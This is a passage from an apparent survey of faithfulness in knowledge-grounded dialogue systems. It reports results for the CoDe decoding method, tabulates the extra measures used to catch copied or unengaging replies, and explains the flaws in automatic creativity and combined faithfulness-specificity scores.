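The weight α rises when the model is more confident with the source than without it, and when the two sets of predictions differ strongly. This is meant to let the model supply the conversational phrasing while the source supplies the facts. A second step favours words closely related to the source.

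Compared with greedy decoding on Llama 2, CoDe raised the share of faithful replies from 86.9% to 90.8% and diversity from 31.4 to 35.6. An older method that only strengthens the influence of the source was almost as faithful, at 90.4%, but its diversity was lower, at 29.2. Human annotators preferred CoDe to greedy decoding for naturalness by 1.5 to 1. The gains were smaller for the largest Qwen model, where faithfulness rose by only 0.7 points.

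### What the studies measure beside faithfulness

Each of these studies adds measures to catch a model that becomes faithful in an unhelpful way.

| Study | Additional measures | What they are meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| *FaithDial* | Cooperativeness, abstractiveness and engagingness, rated by people | Copied or unhelpful replies that give the user nothing to respond to |
| Daheim and colleagues | Abstractiveness, from word overlap and human ratings | Copying |
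| Chawla and colleagues | Specificity, from DialoGPT and human ratings | Replies that don't fit the conversation |
| CHARP | Whether the reply addresses the user's message, judged by people and GPT-4-turbo | Supported but irrelevant facts |
| Yang and colleagues | Diversity, coherence and creativity, plus human ratings | Dull, repetitive or copied replies |

Engagement needs its own rating because it can fall as replies use more of the source. Among Shuster and colleagues' retrieval models, those with a higher Knowledge F1 tended to be less engaging.

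The automatic versions of these measures have flaws of their own. Yang and colleagues define creativity as

creativity = coverage / √density

where coverage is the share of the reply's words that come from passages shared with the source, and density gives extra weight to long copied passages. A ten-word reply copied in one piece has a coverage of 1 and a density of 10, so its creativity is 1/√10 = 0.32. If five of the ten words match the source but no two matches are adjacent, coverage and density are both 0.5 and creativity is 0.71. That is the intended result. But a reply with a single matching word also scores 0.32, the same as the complete copy, and a false statement can score as highly as a true one.

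Combining several scores into one doesn't remove such flaws. Chawla and colleagues took the harmonic mean of automatic faithfulness and specificity scores, which is low if either score is low. The human wizards' replies got 0.231, less than those of any trained model tested, including Dinan and colleagues' original model at 0.268. The entailment model gave the wizards' replies lower scores for going beyond the source, and DialoGPT assigned them a lower probability than the replies of most of the models. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the metrics miss some of the richer and more varied language that people use.
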